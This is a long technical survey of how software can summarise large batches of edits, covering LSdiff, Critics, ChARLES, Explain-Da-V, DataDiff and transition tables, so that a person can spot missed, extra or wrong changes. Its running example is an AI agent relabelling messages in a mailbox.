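Miller and Marshall proposed giving features different weights, so that important ones would split groups and minor ones would not. Users could also choose the features themselves, but none of the roughly 40 people who tried a version of the interface asked to do so, although many wanted a better explanation of the grouping. An AI agent has an advantage in choosing features because it knows the instruction. If the owner asked for 2025 messages with an invoice attached, the year and the type of attachment should split groups, and the day of the week should not. No experiment described here tested grouping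 by the terms of an instruction.

Measures of average purity are no substitute for this, because a group of 5,000 edits with one mistake is 99.98 percent pure but still leaves the owner with that mistake.

### Missed edits never reach the list

Both kinds of interface start from items that the user or the program has already selected. Cluster-based find and replace shows only the text that matches a search pattern, so it leaves out anything the pattern missed. In the labor task, a user who searches only for the whole word "labor" never sees "laborer", however well the program groups the results. Similarly, grouping the 5,000 changed messages in the mailbox can't show the one the agent overlooked.

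Miller and Marshall suggested two ways to address this, both left for future work. The program could search more loosely, for instance by allowing misspellings, or it could apply outlier finding to the text that didn't match and look for pieces that closely resemble the matches. In the mailbox, the second method would compare the 15,000 unchanged messages with the changed ones. The overlooked message should rank near the top because it is from 2025, has the label Billing and has an invoice attached, just like the 4,997 correct edits. The user would have a longer list to check, however, since it would also include similar messages that were correctly left unchanged.

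### Later systems that group or highlight changes

Neither experiment seems to have been replicated, but later systems use both ideas. The closest test is in *CLX* (Jin, Cafarella and colleagues, 2018), which studied people converting messy columns of data to a single format. Its system groups values by character pattern. A column of phone numbers might contain one group written like (734) 645-8397 and another like 734.236.3466. The user picks the desired pattern, the system converts everything else, and the user then checks the list of patterns in the result.

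Jin and colleagues compared this pattern grouping with Flash Fill, an Excel feature that infers a conversion from examples and leaves the user to check it row by row. Nine computer science students worked on samples of 10, 100 and 300 phone numbers, with two, four and six patterns. From the smallest sample to the largest, the time spent checking grew by a factor of 1.3 with pattern groups and 11.4 with Flash Fill. The students using Flash Fill had to look through the whole column for numbers that were still wrong, and the researchers noticed that each remaining error took longer to find than the one before because fewer were left.

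With nine people divided among several conditions, the exact ratios mean little, but the direction makes sense. A column of numbers in six formats has six things to check, whether it holds 300 numbers or 30,000. The students also seem to have understood the patterns, even though Miller and Marshall's users couldn't make sense of feature lists. A pattern such as "three digits, hyphen, three digits, hyphen, four digits" describes the whole value and looks like one, while "not just after Tag" describes a detail of its surroundings. The students also already knew the basics of such patterns, which would have helped.

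Checking by pattern reveals only errors that change the pattern. In the paper's motivating example, Flash Fill turns "+1 724-285-5210" into "(1) 724-285", which would form a separate group and be easy to spot. But if a system converts a date from day/month/year to month-day-year without swapping the first two numbers, the result still has the right pattern. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make this mistake, and that the first conversion it suggested was imperfect about half the time. The user could then choose another from a ranked list, but only after noticing that a date was wrong.

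Language models can help group edits by meaning. Many systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (2025) applied them to changes in a separately edited copy of Russian Wikipedia. A small GPT model summarized each edit, another model turned the summaries into embeddings, and the standard k-means method sorted these into groups. The researchers chose eight groups because that number scored best on a standard measure of separation. The GPT model then described each group.

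This method suits the study's purpose of learning what kinds of changes a large set contains, but it is poorly suited to finding one odd change. K-means assigns every edit to one of the eight groups, so an edit unlike any other normally ends up in the nearest group. The summary written beforehand may already have left out the detail that made the edit odd. Miller and Marshall had considered k-means for their editor and rejected it, partly because it was more likely to mix different things in one group.

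Embeddings also group some kinds of edits better than others. *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) plotted corrections to English sentences according to their embeddings. Corrections to punctuation, spelling and conjunctions tended to form clusters. Corrections that replaced one noun, verb or adjective with another were scattered, since each changed the meaning differently. Corrections of plural nouns and of verb agreement lay close together, perhaps because both often add an "s". A summary that groups edits by embedding could therefore put different kinds of edits together because they look alike, and separate edits of the same kind.

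Long items are also a problem, because one changed sentence has little effect on the embedding of a whole document. *Evalet* (2025), a tool for examining language model outputs, maps fragments of each output instead of the whole text. The same approach could help when an agent edits hundreds of files and only one paragraph in one of them is wrong.

*Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (Gero, Swoopes and colleagues, 2024) also uses highlighting, to help people compare many responses to the same prompt, where an important difference can be hard to see among similar sentences. The interface highlights words that are unique to one response, marks passages that several responses share, and can place corresponding sentences from different responses next to each other. It keeps all the text visible so that users, rather than an algorithm, can decide which differences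 matter. In a study with 24 people, users could manage tasks they had previously considered too difficult. The study used between 9 and 50 responses, and the interface was designed for tens to hundreds. Keeping everything on screen isn't practical for thousands of edits, but highlighting unique words within a large group might be.

Another approach is to highlight the edits most likely to be rejected instead of the most unusual ones. On the programming site Stack Overflow, users can suggest edits to other people's posts, and reviewers accept or reject them. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) describes models that predict the risk of rejection, using either embeddings or 35 features of the edit, the post and the user. Edits above a chosen risk go to a person for immediate review, and the rest stay in the normal queue. Such a model can flag an error even when it is common,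 which outlier highlighting can't do. But it has to learn from reviewers' past decisions, which someone who asks an agent to relabel a mailbox once doesn't have.

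## Describing many changes as rules with exceptions: LSdiff and Critics in code review

Unlike cluster-based find and replace, a summary written as a rule can reveal missed edits. If the rule is that every 2025 message with an invoice moved to Invoices, a program can list any such messages that didn't move. Software researchers have built and tested summaries like this for code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes before accepting them.

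### Why a change to code resembles a bulk edit

A program in a language such as Java consists of classes, each describing one kind of thing. A class contains methods, named pieces of code that other code can run, or "call". A large program has thousands of methods, and each is a bit like a customer record, with fields for its name, its class and the other methods it calls. When a team replaces an old method with a safer one, someone has to update every method that called the old one, which is a bulk edit like relabeling every invoice.

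*Discovering and Representing Systematic Code Changes* (Kim and Notkin, 2009) gives an example from a Java project called carol. A programmer moved methods common to several classes into one shared class, which changed 723 lines in 9 files. A reviewer would want to know whether the programmer missed any part of the move or made other changes along the way. The equivalents in a bulk edit are missed edits and out-of-scope edits.

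Here too, a diff doesn't show missed edits. If a programmer replaces `start()` with `begin()` in two classes but forgets a third, the diff doesn't include the third class.

### How LSdiff finds rules

Kim and Notkin's program, LSdiff (short for Logical Structural Diff), compares two versions of a program in four steps:

1. It turns each version into a list of facts, such as "CmiSvc is a kind of Service" or "the setHost method in CmiSvc calls SQL.exec".
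2. It subtracts one list from the other. Facts found only in the old version are deletions, and facts found only in the new version are additions. It drops differences that come only from renaming something.
3. It searches for if-then rules that account for many deletions or additions at once. It starts with rules that have no conditions and adds one condition at a time, keeping the most promising candidates at each stage.
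4. It picks a small set of rules that together cover as many changes as all the valid rules did, and lists the changes that no rule covers.

In the evaluation, a rule could have at most two conditions. It had to match at least three changes and have an accuracy of at least 0.75, where

accuracy = matches / (matches + exceptions)

A match is an item that meets the rule's conditions and changed as the rule describes. An exception meets the conditions but did not change that way.

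One of Kim and Notkin's examples is a rule that LSdiff writes in logical notation. With *t* for any class and *m* for any method, it amounts to this:

If *t* was a kind of Service and *m* was its setHost method, then *m* no longer calls SQL.exec, unless *t* is NameSvc.

Put more simply, setHost stopped calling SQL.exec in every kind of Service but one. The rule has three matches, CmiSvc, RmiSvc and LmiSvc, and one exception, NameSvc, so its accuracy is 3/4, the minimum allowed. A second rule is that every method that stopped calling SQL.exec started calling SafeSQL.exec. From these two rules, a reviewer learns that the services switched to what looks like a safer command and that NameSvc still uses the old one. The reviewer then has to find out whether the programmer forgot NameSvc or left it alone for a reason.

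Few people can read the logical notation, so Loh and Kim (2010) added a translator to LSdiff that uses templates to put the rules into English. Most people in a preliminary evaluation preferred the English. Miller and Marshall's users were confused by descriptions such as "just before Punctuation", which described how matches looked. LSdiff's English rules instead describe what changed and where, which is closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

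Loh and Kim also show how an exception could help a reviewer find an error. They adapted their example from two versions of dnsjava, a Java library. The diff between them shows 49 separate blocks of changes in 17 files, which LSdiff reduced to six rules. One rule is that all methods in the class TXTRecord were deleted except getCharArray. In the example, a fictional reviewer opens the code and concludes that a colleague overlooked this method. Because the reviewer is fictional, the example doesn't show how often people would investigate such an exception.

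### How much shorter the summaries were

Kim and Notkin ran LSdiff on 10 revisions of carol, 29 releases of dnsjava and 10 versions of LSdiff itself. An ordinary diff averaged 997 changed lines in 16 files, while LSdiff's output averaged 7 rules and 27 leftover facts. The rules covered 75 percent of the changed facts, and the output had about one-ninth as many entries as the full list of those facts.

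Coverage in individual releases can be far from the average. In dnsjava, it ranged from 0 percent, for releases where LSdiff found no rules, to 98 percent. Rules can shorten a summary only if the changes follow a pattern. An agent's bulk edit usually does because it comes from one instruction, so its coverage should be closer to the top of that range.

These figures measure the summary's length, not whether it helps anyone find errors. To gather opinions on its usefulness, Kim and Notkin held a one-hour discussion with five professional engineers who used diff daily and had from 6 to more than 30 years of experience. The engineers tried a web page made by hand from LSdiff's output for one change to carol. One said, "This 'except' thing is great!" Another suggested starting with the rules and then using diff for the details.

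The engineers also had doubts. One wondered what LSdiff would produce from "lots of random changes", and another expected it to "look for relationships that do not exist". Kim moderated the discussion of her own tool, which may have made the engineers more polite. Nobody tested whether they could find a planted error.

### Exceptions reveal missed edits and residuals reveal extra ones

In a summary of a bulk edit, the leftover facts would be called residuals, meaning changes that no rule accounts for. Exceptions and residuals reveal different errors, though they are easy to confuse because both depart from a rule. Suppose a program summarizes the agent's work in the example mailbox with this rule: every message from 2025 that had the label Billing and an attachment with "invoice" in its name moved to Invoices.

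| Message | Meets the conditions | Moved from Billing to Invoices | Place in the summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,997 correct edits | yes | yes | matches |
| Contract named invoice.pdf (misjudged edit) | yes | yes | match |
| Invoice still labeled Billing (missed edit) | yes | no | exception |
| Invoice labeled Internal (wrong-value edit) | yes | no | exception and residual |
| Message from 2024 (out-of-scope edit) | no | yes | residual |

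The rule has 4,998 matches, two exceptions and two residuals. The missed edit appears only as an exception, because there is no change to list. The message from 2024 appears only as a residual, because it doesn't meet the rule's conditions and so can't be an exception to it. The message labeled Internal is both, because it didn't move to Invoices and changed in a way the rule doesn't explain. The contract counts as a match, so it appears in neither list.

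A summary that gives the rule and its exceptions but leaves out the leftover facts would therefore hide the message from 2024. In LSdiff's average output, leftover facts made up 27 of the 34 entries, so anyone who wanted a shorter summary would probably cut them first.

ClusterChanges, another review tool, which Kim, Meng and Zhang describe in *Software Evolution*, groups code changes that depend on each other, such as a change to a method and the changes to the code that calls it. It puts any change unrelated to the rest in a "miscellaneous" group. That group may be the best place to start looking for a stray edit, even though it sounds like the least important part of a review.

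Most of LSdiff's leftover facts were presumably ordinary changes, since programmers often do several things at once. A leftover change is more suspicious in a bulk edit because the agent had only one task. If one rule covers 4,998 changes and two are left over, the owner has good reason to open both.

A change can also be missing from both lists if the program doesn't record that kind of fact. LSdiff records which methods exist and what they call, but not the numbers inside them. If a programmer changed a tax rate from 20 percent to 2, LSdiff's facts would stay the same, and its summary would omit the change. Likewise, a summary based only on labels wouldn't show that the agent had also archived a message.

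### What the limits do to small groups

LSdiff's minimum limits on matches and accuracy are meant to keep out rules that reflect coincidence. When a rule falls below either limit, LSdiff discards it, and its exceptions disappear from the summary. The changes that matched the rule become residuals unless another rule covers them.

The table applies the limits of three matches and 75 percent accuracy to groups of different sizes. It assumes that every item in the group should have changed in the same way and that no other rule fits.

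| Items in the group | Missed | Accuracy | What the summary contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 2 residuals |
| 4 | 1 | 75% | a rule with 1 exception |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 3 residuals |
| 7 | 1 | 86% | a rule with 1 exception |
| 7 | 2 | 71% | 5 residuals |
| 5,000 | 1 | 99.98% | a rule with 1 exception |
| 5,000 | 1,250 | 75% | a rule with 1,250 exceptions |

A missed edit can therefore show up as an exception only in a group of at least four. The row with seven items and one miss is a real case from UCLA's user guide to the tool, *Logical Structural Diff*, where a rule about deleted methods in dnsjava has six matches and one exception. If the programmer had left one more of those methods in place, the rule would have held for only 71 percent of them, and the summary would have mentioned neither exception.

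The limits hardly matter for the mailbox, where one rule covers thousands of messages. They matter more when one instruction produces groups of very different sizes. Suppose an agent assigns customers to new salespeople by country, and only three customers are in Malta. If the agent skips one of them, the summary shows two changes for Malta and omits the skipped customer.

Because a rule needs at least three matches, a single stray edit can't form one, so it stays among the residuals unless a broader rule absorbs it. But if the agent wrongly relabels all three messages from one supplier, LSdiff could turn those edits into a rule with 100 percent accuracy, which would make the errors look intended.

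Lower limits would reveal more missed edits in small groups but also produce many more rules. With a minimum of one match, any single change could become a rule, and the summary could be as long as the diff.

### When a rule is too broad

A short summary needs broad rules, but a broad rule can count a mistaken edit as a match. The mailbox instruction has three conditions (the year, the old label and the attachment), while LSdiff's evaluation allowed only two. Suppose 1,000 Billing messages from 2024 also have an attachment with "invoice" in its name, including the one the agent changed by mistake. LSdiff could then find the rule that every Billing message with such an attachment moved to Invoices. This rule has 4,999 matches and 1,001 exceptions, so its accuracy is 83 percent and LSdiff would accept it.

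The 2024 message now matches, and the missed edit is one of 1,001 exceptions. A rule for 2025 messages with these attachments would be far more accurate but would cover one fewer change. LSdiff's last step would drop the narrower rule as redundant because the broad rule already covers every change it does.

Allowing a third condition would make the correct rule possible, but LSdiff tries shorter rules first and could still select the broad one. A stricter accuracy limit would exclude the broad rule but would also lose more rules for small groups. The underlying problem is that LSdiff learns the rule from the changes, including the wrong ones, without access to what the programmer was asked to do. A user who writes the rule in advance avoids this problem.

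### How Critics starts from one change

Kim also worked on a later tool, Critics, in which the reviewer helps write the rule. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2015) presented it in *Interactive Code Review for Systematic Changes*. The reviewer selects one change that looks right, and Critics turns it into a template with before and after versions. The template includes nearby unchanged code that the change depends on. The reviewer can then generalize the template, for example by letting a variable have any name or removing a condition.

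Critics compares the template with the whole program. It classifies code that fits both versions of the template as a similar change. If code fits the "before" version but not the "after" version, the programmer either forgot to change it or changed it incorrectly, and Critics reports it as an anomaly.

Zhang (2019) describes Critics in more detail in the dissertation *Leveraging Program Commonalities and Variations for Systematic Software Development and Maintenance*, using the example of a change of over 450 lines in 42 places. The reviewer, Barry, selects one updated method and searches for others like it. Critics finds a method that has the same surrounding code but that the programmer forgot to update. Barry then allows any variable name, and the next search also finds a correct update that used the name `ev` instead of `event`. Finally, Barry removes a condition about the surrounding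 code and finds a method in which the programmer swapped EXPAND and COLLAPSE, so that the program would do the opposite of what it should. LSdiff would probably miss this error, since the method uses the same two words in either order.

Critics also reports code that fits the template only after the change. This can reveal out-of-scope edits that resemble the selected change but occur in different surrounding code. Critics doesn't report an extra edit that looks nothing like the selected change, because it fits neither version of the template. Critics has no list of residuals, so the reviewer would still need the diff to find such an edit.

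### The study with 12 participants

Zhang and colleagues tested Critics with 12 students, who each reviewed two sets of changes to Eclipse, a program for writing software. They used Critics for one and Eclipse's own diff and text search for the other. One set had 190 changed lines and the other had 680. For each, the students looked at one given change and answered three multiple-choice questions:

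- How many other methods changed in a similar way?
- Which of four methods had an inconsistent change?
- How many methods had similar code but missed the update?

Zhang and colleagues report that people using Critics gave 47.3 percent more correct answers and took 31.9 percent less time. The table gives data from Zhang's dissertation on how many of the six people in each condition answered correctly and on the average times, in minutes and seconds.

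| Question | 190 lines, Critics | 190 lines, Eclipse | 680 lines, Critics | 680 lines, Eclipse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar changes | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Inconsistent change | 6 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Missed updates | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time | 18:32 | 20:24 | 20:20 | 30:53 |

With Critics, 33 of 36 answers were correct, compared with 20 of 36 with Eclipse, which suggests a larger gain in accuracy than the headline figure. The gain in time is smaller. People saved about six minutes on average, which is 32 percent of the time they took with Critics but only 24 percent of the time they took with Eclipse, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .12).

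The results for errors are stronger. Critics users found significantly more inconsistent changes (p = .02) and more missed updates (p = .047). The dissertation reports two different scores for Eclipse users on missed updates, 4 of 12 in the text and 7 of 12 in the table. By either count, most of the advantage came from the larger set of changes. Zhang explains that people could easily think of good search words for the small set but struggled with the large one.

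The task was easier than an ordinary review. People knew from the question about the inconsistent change that one existed, and they had four methods to choose from. All three questions were about changes similar to a given one, so the study did not test whether anyone would notice an unrelated extra edit.

Not all the errors were isolated. In the larger set, 9 methods had the right update and 11 had missed it, all 11 in another file. LSdiff might have hidden this problem, because it could have found a rule that applied only to the class the programmer had changed and so had no exceptions. A person using Critics could avoid this by deciding that the location didn't matter.

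In the smaller set, three methods had the right update, one had a wrong update and two had none. Even if the wrong update counted as a match, a rule covering all six would be only 67 percent accurate. That is below LSdiff's minimum accuracy, so LSdiff would discard the rule and not report the two missing updates.

Critics' results depend on how well the reviewer generalizes the template. In the larger set, people often stopped after two or three rounds, before the template was general enough to find everything. Zhang also simulated a reviewer who generalized one detail at a time and undid any step that made the results worse. On six sets of similar changes, the resulting templates found 87 percent of the right places on average and no wrong ones, but in one set they found only a third. Lase, an older tool that builds a template automatically from two examples, averaged 84 percent and also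 found only a third of the places in one set.

Six Salesforce employees tried Critics on changes their colleagues had made, ranging from 484 to 2,224 lines. All six wanted it added to their review software. Their comments suggest why reviews fail to catch missed edits. One said that reviewers don't usually check unchanged code deliberately. Another said the team relied on automated tests to catch places someone had forgotten to edit, and that this did not work very well.

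### Whether separating the changes is enough

Both tools group related changes and also search for items that break the pattern. An experiment with 28 professional programmers and students suggests that this search matters. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2019), Di Biase and colleagues gave them about 100 changed lines with three planted defects. The lines combined a new behavior for an enemy in a computer game with an unrelated reorganization of existing code. Half the reviewers received the two changes together, and the other half received them separately.

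Separating the changes did not help reviewers find more defects. The 14 reviewers who saw all the changes together found 20 defects in total, and the 14 who saw them separately found 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .6). But separation reduced false alarms from six to one (p = .03), and review times were similar.

The researchers divided the changes themselves, so poor grouping can't explain the result. Even with so few lines to read, reviewers across both conditions found only 37 of a possible 84 defects, and only one person found the third defect.

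## Comparing a table before and after: fitted explanations and distributions

LSdiff leaves numbers out of its facts, yet many bulk edits change only numbers. An agent might raise 5,000 prices, recalculate a column of discounts or update every employee's bonus. A rule describing such an edit needs a formula as well as a condition. Several research programs work out both by comparing the table before and after the edit. Totals, transition tables and histograms summarize the same comparison without rules.

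### Three exact rules or one rough one

He et al. explain their system, ChARLES, with a table of nine employees whose company changed its bonus policy. In 2016 every bonus was 10 percent of salary. In 2017 it depended on the previous bonus, the employee's degree and their years of experience. The last two columns below show the bonus predicted by one rough rule, a 6 percent raise for everyone, and how far it is from the real bonus.

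| Employee | Degree | Years in 2016 | Bonus 2016 | Bonus 2017 | 2016 plus 6% | Miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anne | PhD | 2 | $23,000 | $25,150 | $24,380 | $770 |
| Bob | PhD | 3 | $25,000 | $27,250 | $26,500 | $750 |
| Frank | PhD | 1 | $21,000 | $23,050 | $22,260 | $790 |
| Amber | master's | 5 | $16,000 | $17,440 | $16,960 | $480 |
| Tom | master's | 4 | $15,000 | $16,400 | $15,900 | $500 |
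| Lucy | master's | 4 | $15,000 | $16,400 | $15,900 | $500 |
| Allen | master's | 1 | $13,000 | $13,790 | $13,780 | $10 |
| Cathy | bachelor's | 2 | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,660 | $660 |
| James | bachelor's | 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,720 | $720 |

Three rules reproduce every change exactly:

- Employees with a PhD get 5 percent more than last year, plus $1,000.
- Employees with a master's degree and at least three years of experience get 4 percent more, plus $800.
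- Employees with a master's degree and less than three years of experience get 3 percent more, plus $400.

Cathy and James meet none of these conditions, so their bonuses stay the same.

The rule "everyone receives about 6 percent more" is much shorter, but its errors add up to $5,180, when the bonuses rose by only $11,480 in total. Only Allen's raise was close to 6 percent. Six people got between 9 and 10 percent, and Cathy and James got no raise, although anyone who read only the short rule would think they had.

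### How ChARLES finds and ranks its rules

ChARLES has to recover the policy from the two tables alone, by finding groups of employees whose bonuses changed by the same formula. This is circular, because the program must choose a group's members before it can work out their formula, but it can only check that choice by trying a formula on them.

The program in He and colleagues' 2024 preprint first fitted one straight line to the whole table, measured how far each row lay from it, and used k-means to group rows at similar distances. It then described these groups by columns such as education and fitted a new line to each group.

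The version that He and colleagues published in 2025 builds a tree of yes/no questions instead. For the bonus table, the questions are whether the employee has a PhD, whether they have a master's degree, and whether they have less than three years of experience. Each path through the tree ends in a group with its own formula. To choose a question, the program tries the possible ways of dividing the rows, fits a line to each part and keeps the division with the smallest total error. Because it compares errors after only one division, it can reject a division that would have led to a smaller error after further divisions. ChARLES therefore builds many trees from different random selections of columns and treats each tree as a candidate summary.

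It ranks the candidates by this score:

Score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × interpretability

The weight α ranges from 0 to 1 and defaults to 0.5. Accuracy falls as the total gap between the formulas' results and the real values grows. Interpretability is higher when a summary has fewer rules, simpler conditions and formulas, conditions that cover more rows, and rounder numbers, so "Age > 25" scores higher than "Age > 23.796". By default, the user sees the ten best summaries. In the demonstration, the three bonus rules ranked first with a score of 89 percent.

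He and colleagues describe accuracy only as an inverse of the summed gaps and don't give its exact scale. The calculations below assume it is 1 minus the total error divided by the total change. The three exact rules then have an accuracy of 1, so their score of 0.89 implies an interpretability of 0.78. The 6 percent rule has an accuracy of 0.55. With perfect interpretability, it would score 0.77 at the default setting and would overtake the exact rules only if the user lowered α below about 0.33.

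### What one wrong bonus costs

Suppose the update also raised James's bonus from $12,000 to $12,100. The policy gives no raise to employees with a bachelor's degree, so this edit is out of scope. The three rules now miss by $100 out of a total change of $11,580. Their accuracy falls from 1 to 0.991 and their score from 0.89 to 0.886, which still rounds to 89 percent.

The same mistake makes the rough rule look more accurate. Under that rule, a 6 percent raise would have given James $12,720. The mistaken figure of $12,100 is closer to that than the correct bonus was, so the rule's total error drops from $5,180 to $5,080.

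In a larger table, a single wrong bonus barely lowers the score. If the company had 1,000 copies of each employee (9,000 people) and only one James had the wrong bonus, the error would be $100 out of about $11.5 million, and the score of the exact rules would fall by about 0.000004.

ChARLES could restore full accuracy by adding a rule for that one person, but the summary would be longer and the new condition would cover a single row. Suppose the extra rule lowered interpretability by 0.05. Adding it would then raise the score only if α were above 0.85 in the table of nine, or above 0.9998 in the table of 9,000. The larger the bulk edit, the more strongly this kind of ranking favors a summary that omits the stray edit.

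Other ways of balancing accuracy against brevity treat a stray edit differently. In *Explaining differences between unaligned table snapshots*, Fink, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2020) choose the explanation with the shortest description, a principle called minimum description length. The description includes both the rules and the corrections needed for items the rules get wrong. A wrong bonus therefore adds its own entry, which doesn't shrink as the table grows.

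### Listing the rows that miss their formula

A program can also keep the short rules and list the stray edit separately. For each row, it subtracts the value given by the group's formula from the actual value, and lists the row if the two differ. Under the three exact rules, James should have $12,000 but has $12,100, so he is listed with a difference of $100. He is the only person on the list, whether the company has nine employees or 9,000. The list is a numeric version of the exceptions and residuals in a rule-based summary of code.

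ChARLES's interface doesn't include such a list. It shows each group as a rectangle sized by its number of members, and displays the accuracy of the group's formula when the user points to the rectangle. In the larger company, the group with bachelor's degrees would have 2,000 members, and one wrong bonus would hardly affect the displayed accuracy.

The list is useful only if the rules are nearly exact. None of the nine employees fits the 6 percent rule. James's gap of $620 is the fifth largest, but it was the fourth largest when the bonus was correct.

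A small group can also absorb the error, because the program fits its formulas to the edited data. Only Cathy and James have a bachelor's degree, and a straight line can pass through any two points. Here it is

new bonus = 1.1 × old bonus − $1,100

which gives exactly $11,000 for Cathy and $12,100 for James. The list of misses is then empty, and the mistake has become a policy of a 10 percent raise minus $1,100, with numbers round enough to score well on interpretability.

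In the company of 9,000, the correct rows keep the fitted formula close to the right one. It is ten cents too high for the 999 other employees with James's old bonus and $99.90 too low for James. If the program ignored misses under a dollar, it would list only James.

ChARLES is a proof of concept that explains changes only in numeric columns, so it couldn't summarize the relabeled mailbox. It also assumes that nobody added or deleted rows, so it wouldn't account for a customer the agent had removed. Because ChARLES has only the data to work with, He and colleagues caution that its rules may differ from the real reasons for a change. They demonstrate the system on the bonus table and on salary records from Montgomery County, Maryland, but report no user study.

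### What Explain-Da-V and DataDiff infer

*Explaining Dataset Changes for Semantic Data Versioning with Explain-Da-V* (Shraga and Miller, 2023) presents a system that handles more kinds of change. It is meant for people who receive a new version of a dataset without a record of how a colleague produced it. For numeric columns, the system fits formulas that can include squares, ratios, logarithms and column totals. For categories it builds decision trees, and for text it searches for a short program, such as one that extracts the age rating from "Moana (U)". It can also explain why rows disappeared, such as because they had missing values or were duplicates.

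Its main measure is validity, the share of rows that an explanation reproduces exactly:

validity = rows reproduced exactly / all rows

An error of $100 therefore counts as much as an error of $100,000. Explain-Da-V picks the explanation with the highest validity and uses brevity only to break ties, whereas ChARLES lets brevity outweigh accuracy. Explain-Da-V's approach should favor an explanation that accounts for a stray edit over one that doesn't, but the program stops searching once an explanation passes a validity threshold, which Shraga and Miller set at 0.95. Almost 70 percent of searches ended this way. In a table of 5,000 rows, an explanation with a validity of 0.95 could be wrong about 250 of them.

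Shraga and Miller tested the program on 342 versions of five datasets, with 1,702 changes in all. The datasets covered films, basketball players, wines, iris flowers and passengers on the Titanic. Average validity ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, while the best competing program scored between 0.26 and 0.44. On a separate benchmark taken from real data-processing code, its lead was much smaller, 0.82 to 0.78. Shraga and Miller measured whether the explanations reproduced the data but didn't test whether people could use them.

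Shraga and Miller made the benchmark's versions by applying known transformations, so the changes followed rules. But between 11 and 36 percent of the explanations, depending on the dataset, still failed to reproduce at least one row. In those cases, a list of misses would include correct rows, and a reader would have to find the stray edit among them.

An explanation can fit every row and still be wrong. In basketball, a double-double means reaching ten or more in two categories, such as points and assists. Explain-Da-V explained a column marking double-doubles with the rule that the player had more than 10 assists. The rule fitted because every player in the data with that many assists also had more than 10 points. An empty list of misses therefore shows only that some rule fits the data, which may not be the rule the user had in mind.

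Explain-Da-V also doesn't support separate formulas for separate groups, and He et al. found that it failed on the nine-person bonus table for this reason. Esmailoghli and Weidlich (2025) object in *The Past Still Matters* that it compares isolated pairs of tables and wouldn't scale to very large collections. These objections matter less for a single bulk edit, which has one table before and one after.

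*DataDiff* (Yilmaz, Wattanawaroon and colleagues, 2018) summarizes changes to a table as a short list of database commands, such as "multiply the price by 1.05 where the price is under $100". The program matches rows by an identifier and looks for one formula that fits all the modified values in a column. If it finds none, it looks for a point where it can split the column, using one formula for values below that point and another for values above it. The seven changed bonuses in the bonus table need three formulas, so a single split wouldn't be enough.

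DataDiff treats deleted rows more strictly than LSdiff treats exceptions. It looks for conditions that describe the deleted rows and rejects any condition that also fits a row still in the table. It lists any remaining deletions by identifier. Suppose an agent had to delete 1,000 customers who had been inactive since 2019, but also deleted one active customer. DataDiff could describe the 1,000 correct deletions with one condition and list the active customer on a separate line.

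If the agent instead deleted 999 of the inactive customers and missed one, the condition "inactive since 2019" would also match a customer still in the table, so DataDiff couldn't use it. The program would have to find narrower conditions or list the deleted customers by identifier, which could add hundreds of lines to the summary without naming the customer the agent missed.

DataDiff shows a sample of the changed rows alongside the commands. Users can also rewrite a command and test whether the list of commands still turns the old table into the new one exactly. Yilmaz and colleagues demonstrated DataDiff on tables such as Chicago's food inspection records but reported no measurements of its accuracy or usefulness.

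### Totals and transition tables for the mailbox

Counting labels is simpler than fitting rules and works for any column with a small number of possible values. Suppose that, before the task, 8,000 of the 20,000 messages in the example mailbox had the label Billing, 500 had Invoices, 2,000 had Internal and the rest had other labels. The totals are as follows:

| Label | Before | After | Change | After a perfect edit |
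| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | 8,000 | 3,000 | −5,000 | 3,001 |
| Invoices | 500 | 5,499 | +4,999 | 5,499 |
| Internal | 2,000 | 2,001 | +1 | 2,000 |
| Others | 9,500 | 9,500 | 0 | 9,500 |

The owner wouldn't have the last column to compare with, so the only clue would be the extra message under Internal, a label that the task should not have affected. The clue is weak, because if two new internal messages arrived during the task, the +1 would become +3, and the owner would probably attribute the whole increase to new mail.

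The transition table has a row for each old label and a column for each new one:

| Old label | Now Billing | Now Invoices | Now Internal | Now others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Billing | 3,000 | 4,999 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoices | 0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| Internal | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,500 |

The wrong-value edit, which changed the total for Internal by one message in 2,000, now has its own cell. New mail doesn't add to that cell's count, because a new message has no old label. The owner asked for no changes from Billing to Internal, so any nonzero count there is an error.

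The other three stray edits remain hidden. The 2024 message and the contract are among the 4,999 that went from Billing to Invoices, and the missed invoice is among the 3,000 that stayed in Billing. Even an owner who knew that 4,999 messages should move would see nothing wrong with that count.

A swap makes individual records wrong without changing the totals. If one salesperson has 40 customers and a colleague has 35, and an agent swaps one customer from each, the totals are still 40 and 35. Only the transition table shows that two customers moved.

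Some errors offset each other even in the transition table. The 2024 message was wrongly moved out of Billing and the missed invoice was wrongly left there, so if these were the only errors in the mailbox, every cell would match the result of a perfect edit. Separating the table by year would reveal the errors, because the 2024 message would be counted in its own cell.

Each additional column makes the table larger. With 20 labels, a transition table has 400 cells, of which 380 represent changes, and splitting it by year over ten years gives 4,000 cells. A summary can leave out the empty cells, which reduces the mailbox table to two lines: 4,999 messages from Billing to Invoices and one from Billing to Internal. This doesn't help for columns such as names or phone numbers, where nearly every row has its own pair of old and new values and the table becomes a list of every change.

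### Histograms of values and of changes

Columns of amounts have the same problem. The nine employees have eight different pairs of old and new bonuses, since only Tom and Lucy share one. A histogram avoids this by counting how many values fall within each range. But if each bar covers $1,000, starting at $11,000, then $12,000 and $12,100 fall in the same bar, and James's wrong bonus doesn't change the chart.

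In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) call a change in the data that doesn't change the chart a "confuser". They showed people 20 charts, 19 of random samples from an ordinary bell curve and one in which a fifth of the values were identical. Only 35 percent of answers picked out the flawed chart when the data was drawn as heavily smoothed curves, compared with 85 percent when it was drawn as rows of faint dots, which looked darker where many overlapped. In a 5,000-item bulk edit, a fifth would be 1,000 items, far more than a stray edit.

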